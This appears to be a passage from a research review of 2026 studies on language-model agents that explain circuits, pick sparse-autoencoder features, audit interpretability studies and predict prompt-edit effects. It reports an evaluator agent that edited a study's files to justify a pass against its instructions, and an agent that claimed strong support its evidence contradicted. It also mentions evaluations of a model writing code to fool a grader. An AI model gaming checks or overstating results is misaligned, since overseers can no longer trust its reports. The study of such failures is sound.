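Language-model agents can now carry out most of the loop by writing and running their own code. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built one called HyVE and tested it in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* HyVE receives a circuit that someone has already located, along with some inputs and outputs, and has to work out what each component does:

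1. Observe. Write code that inspects the component's activations and attention patterns.
2. Hypothesise. Propose a role in a sentence or two.
3. Validate. Write down an intervention and the result that would refute the hypothesis, then run it and decide.
4. If the result refutes the hypothesis, add it to the record of failures and return to step 2. After three hypotheses, keep the latest as a tentative answer and move on.

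For example, one small transformer computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". HyVE found that the first neuron block's outputs differed in size between "x" and other tokens, and proposed that the block detects "x". It planned to patch the block's output from an "x" token to a non-"x" token, and vice versa, and check whether the network's answer changed as if the token itself had changed, which few rival explanations would predict.

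The benchmark contains 84 transformers with 163 components whose roles are known. Each transformer began as a short program compiled with Tracr, and further training made its weights look more like those of an ordinary network. Khan and colleagues chose artificial networks partly because an agent may have been trained on descriptions of the famous natural circuits. Two of the four models they tested, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded all the written answers. Khan and colleagues counted the lower grade, partly to limit any bias towards a model's own work. People rated the test plans for 17 of the components.

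| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role, out of five categories | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the description, 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of test plans, 0 to 2 | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

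Always choosing the most common category would score 44% on roles, so the accuracy there is less impressive than it looks. Descriptions are a harder test, and no model averaged above 0.6 on them.

The three stronger models' hypotheses nearly always followed from the observations, and most problems arose in later steps. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but almost half of its code failed, often because of mismatched array shapes or a miscounted token position. Other plans tested only part of the claim. For example, in a network that flags spam words, HyVE proposed that a neuron block combines information from earlier tokens. It planned to patch the block at the spam words, ablate one neuron and look for a drop in performance. Almost any explanation in which the block matters predicts such a drop, so seeing one would be only weak evidence for HyVE's hypothesis.

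When Khan and colleagues removed the validation step, accuracy on the whole task fell by 14 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Claude, but by only 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. Agents can apparently get many answers right without testing them. On a subset of 31 networks, Claude Code, a general coding agent given the same material but no prescribed steps, described the task correctly as often as HyVE did. It intervened on only 15 of the networks, relied on observation for 12, and guessed from the inputs and outputs for the other 4 without loading the network.

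Guessing may work less well outside small artificial networks. Khan and colleagues also gave HyVE a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude explained eight components correctly and two partly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. Gemini, which had been the best at describing the artificial tasks, got seven of the ten wrong. It often treated a component as a cause because the component's output correlated with the answer, even when intervening on the component made little difference.

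### Choosing a cause without intervening

A larger benchmark measures how far observation alone can take an agent. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), Tan, He and colleagues gave ten agents a concept, such as Portuguese text, and a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features for one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. An agent could write its own texts and see which features they activated, but it could not steer. After it had submitted one feature, the evaluators used that feature to steer the model and had GPT-4o rate from 0 to 4 how strongly the replies expressed the concept:

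steering score = 100 × (rating with the feature − rating of the better control) / 4

The controls were no steering and steering with a random direction of equal length. Tan and colleagues also scored how well each feature's activation separated texts with the concept from similar texts without it. Each agent attempted 20 concepts, three times each.

| Score, out of 100 | Best agent | Reference features chosen by experts |
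|---|---|---|
| Separating texts | 92.9 (Kimi K3) | 98.9 |
| Steering | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) | 57.8 |

The agents almost matched the experts at finding features that respond to a concept, but their features had much less effect on what the model wrote. Part of that gap may exist because the evaluators adjusted the steering strength for the agents' features to limit garbled text, but kept it fixed for the reference features. The scores also don't measure how well the agents would do if they could steer during the search.

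Some failures came from misreading the test results. In the task about Portuguese, Claude Opus 5 wrote a sensible set of matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). Steering with that feature produced no Portuguese. Yet in the task about cats, the same model tested a promising feature on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter" and rejected it because it responded to the letters "cat".

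People also reason differently when they can intervene. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers while they debugged CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words written across a picture made the model misclassify it. In the other, replacing a man with a woman moved the predicted job towards a lower-status one. Participants first saw a ranked list of learned features with example images, then got sliders that multiplied a feature's activation by any value from 0 to 2.

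With only the list, all eight looked for features that seemed to be associated with the error. With the sliders, all eight ran at least one causal test, and six stated a hypothesis beforehand. Seven worked mainly by suppressing suspected features, which tests whether a feature is necessary for the error. Only two tried amplifying a feature that should support the right answer. The interface may have encouraged suppression, because its list started with the features that contributed most to the wrong prediction.

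All eight participants corrected both errors, but this doesn't show that they understood them. One fixed the picture with the writing on the fourth attempt without having recognised the problem or identified the responsible feature. Moving sliders until one picture comes out right is another way of fitting an explanation to old results, and three participants pointed out that such a fix might not work on other pictures. Labarta and colleagues also caution that both causes were easy to see in the images. Participants needed fewer attempts on the second task (1.5 on average, compared with 2.1 on the first), but everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice could explain the difference.

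### Checking what the agents report

The obvious way to grade an interpretability agent is to compare its conclusions with published ones. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, did this with an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 and six published circuit analyses, including the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. The agent ran an average of 4.5 rounds of experiments per component. A version that received one fixed batch of results and answered immediately did about as well.

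One possible reason is that Claude remembered the published circuit. When asked about the indirect object circuit without running any experiments, it listed the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads and most of the other classes by layer and number. It made a few mistakes, such as including heads 1.4 and 2.2 among the duplicate token heads. It never mentioned recognising the task while working on it. An agent that has read a paper is likely to agree with it whatever the agent's own experiments find, so the agreement is weak evidence that the experiments support the paper.

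To see how much the agent relied on its data, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy dropped substantially only when scrambled values made up more than 70% of the mixture. The drop shows that the agent was not working from memory alone. Its steady accuracy with fewer scrambled values could come from memory or from an ability to interpret noisy data.

The published answer may also be wrong. An earlier paper called head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous token head, but in 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's output. They used the size of this change as a distance between heads and scored how well each grouping kept similar heads together, on a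 scale from −1 to 1. For the circuit in GPT-2 small, the published classes scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and random groups −0.28. The check does not evaluate the descriptions attached to the groups.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, check the whole study instead. Their system, MechEvalAgent, reads a report, runs its code, repeats the experiments and tests the finding on new data and another model. They applied it to 30 interpretability studies: ten by people, ten in which an agent tried to replicate a known result, and ten in which an agent explored an open question.

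More than 90% of the studies failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence. The marking was strict, since an item failed if any one of three runs of the evaluator failed it, and many of the errors were missing packages or bugs that the agent had fixed a few lines later. The more serious cases were conclusions that contradicted their own evidence:

- An agent wrote that its results "strongly supports" its account of the indirect object task, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the network's performance.
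- In a study of unanswerable questions, ablating the supposedly important circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components.
- A study of acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 from the first 20 examples without mentioning the selection. On the full dataset it was 0.72.

People who went through the same checklists found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. It took under half an hour for most of the agents' studies, while people took 2.2 hours per study on average. Versions of MechEvalAgent that could only read the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed with the human judgements much less often. Those judgements came from three reviewers who co-wrote the paper, and only one reviewed each study. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, though its instructions forbade this.

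### Predicting interventions that nobody has run

Researchers could skip many of the runs if a program could learn to predict the effects of some interventions from the results of others. In one version of this idea, which Tomaszewski calls Self-Interventional Learning, a system ablates its own components, records the consequences and trains a model to predict the effects of ablations it hasn't tried.

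The main tests used a small artificial network with 24 components. The designer knew their roles, but the learner didn't. For each ablation, the learner measured

C = average squared change in the output probability / variance of the normal output probability

It ablated every component separately, then a number of pairs. For a pair i and j, the interaction is

J = C(i and j) − C(i) − C(j)

Like the cross-interaction described earlier, J is positive for redundant components and negative for components that contribute only when both are working. Tomaszewski calls the second case synergy.

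| Pairs ablated during learning | Average error on untried pairs | Rank correlation with the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0335 | 0.629 |
| 56 | 0.0148 | 0.883 |

These are averages over 30 versions of the network, and the error fell with more experience in almost all of them. The 56 pairs are about a fifth of the 276 possible pairs of 24 components. In another experiment, Tomaszewski shuffled the records to match each consequence with the wrong pair. The error rose from 0.0138 to 0.0740, so the learner had picked up more than the typical size of an effect.

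The learner reliably recovered redundancy but not synergy. It also learned no faster when a heuristic picked the pairs than when they were picked at random. This result covers only one heuristic, which did not look for experiments where explicit rival explanations disagree. Still, it shows that a plausible rule for choosing experiments may not reduce the number needed.

Tomaszewski then let the learner use its predictions to choose a change to the network, and measured regret, which is 0 for the best available choice and 1 for the worst. Regret was 0.38 when choosing at random and 0.26 when using the predictions, but the predictions did not do significantly better than a simpler policy based directly on the measured effects. In a larger image classifier, the learner could predict which repairs would protect the network from damage, but choosing by these predictions was no better than using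 the same budget to try repairs directly. In a network with 24 components, one could run all 276 pairs. Prediction would save many more runs in a layer with millions of pairs, but these experiments don't show that it would work at that scale.

### Predicting behaviour from activations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether seeing a large language model's activations helps anyone predict how edits to the prompt will change its behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, takes many prompts, most of them from real conversations, samples 30 responses to each, and flags odd behaviour. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs.

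In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". When "max" is 10 and "min" is 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave a wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 responses, which showed that the original names had caused it.

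Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The answer was yes if the edit moved its frequency by at least 50 percentage points and no if it moved it by at most 15. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, had to answer from the original conversation, either alone or with one of three tools for reading the target model's activations:

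- An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder with a written label for each feature.

None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and predictors from three companies, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings didn't change it. The tools influenced individual answers, but the cases where they helped were offset by others where they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their output nearly always mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

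Probes have the same weakness. The study provides less evidence about interventions on activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and patching because a predictor that could intervene might have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

Most of the behaviours were also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. Anthropic uses similar tools in its published safety evaluations to examine more sophisticated behaviours, such as a model writing code to fool a grader, and these may have clearer internal representations. In a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues accept this possibility but still advise treating causal claims based on the tools' output as only suggestive, and confirming them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations.

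The same questions were more useful for training. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially on new conversations, including some from a different source. They also improved on a task absent from the training data, where the prompt contains a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" and the model must predict whether removing the hint would change its answer. On the new conversations, the trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same text.

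A model trained in this way might be using its own internal state, or it might only have learned how it tends to behave. To distinguish the two, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. If a model had private access to its own workings, it should predict itself better than the other model could after identical training, but Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They note that a 2026 paper by Belinda Li and colleagues, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did find one on tasks with hints.

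Teaching the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. On the task with hints, the large model's accuracy at attributing its answer to the hint rose from 59% to 68%, but the small model didn't improve. Karvonen and colleagues also gave the explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.
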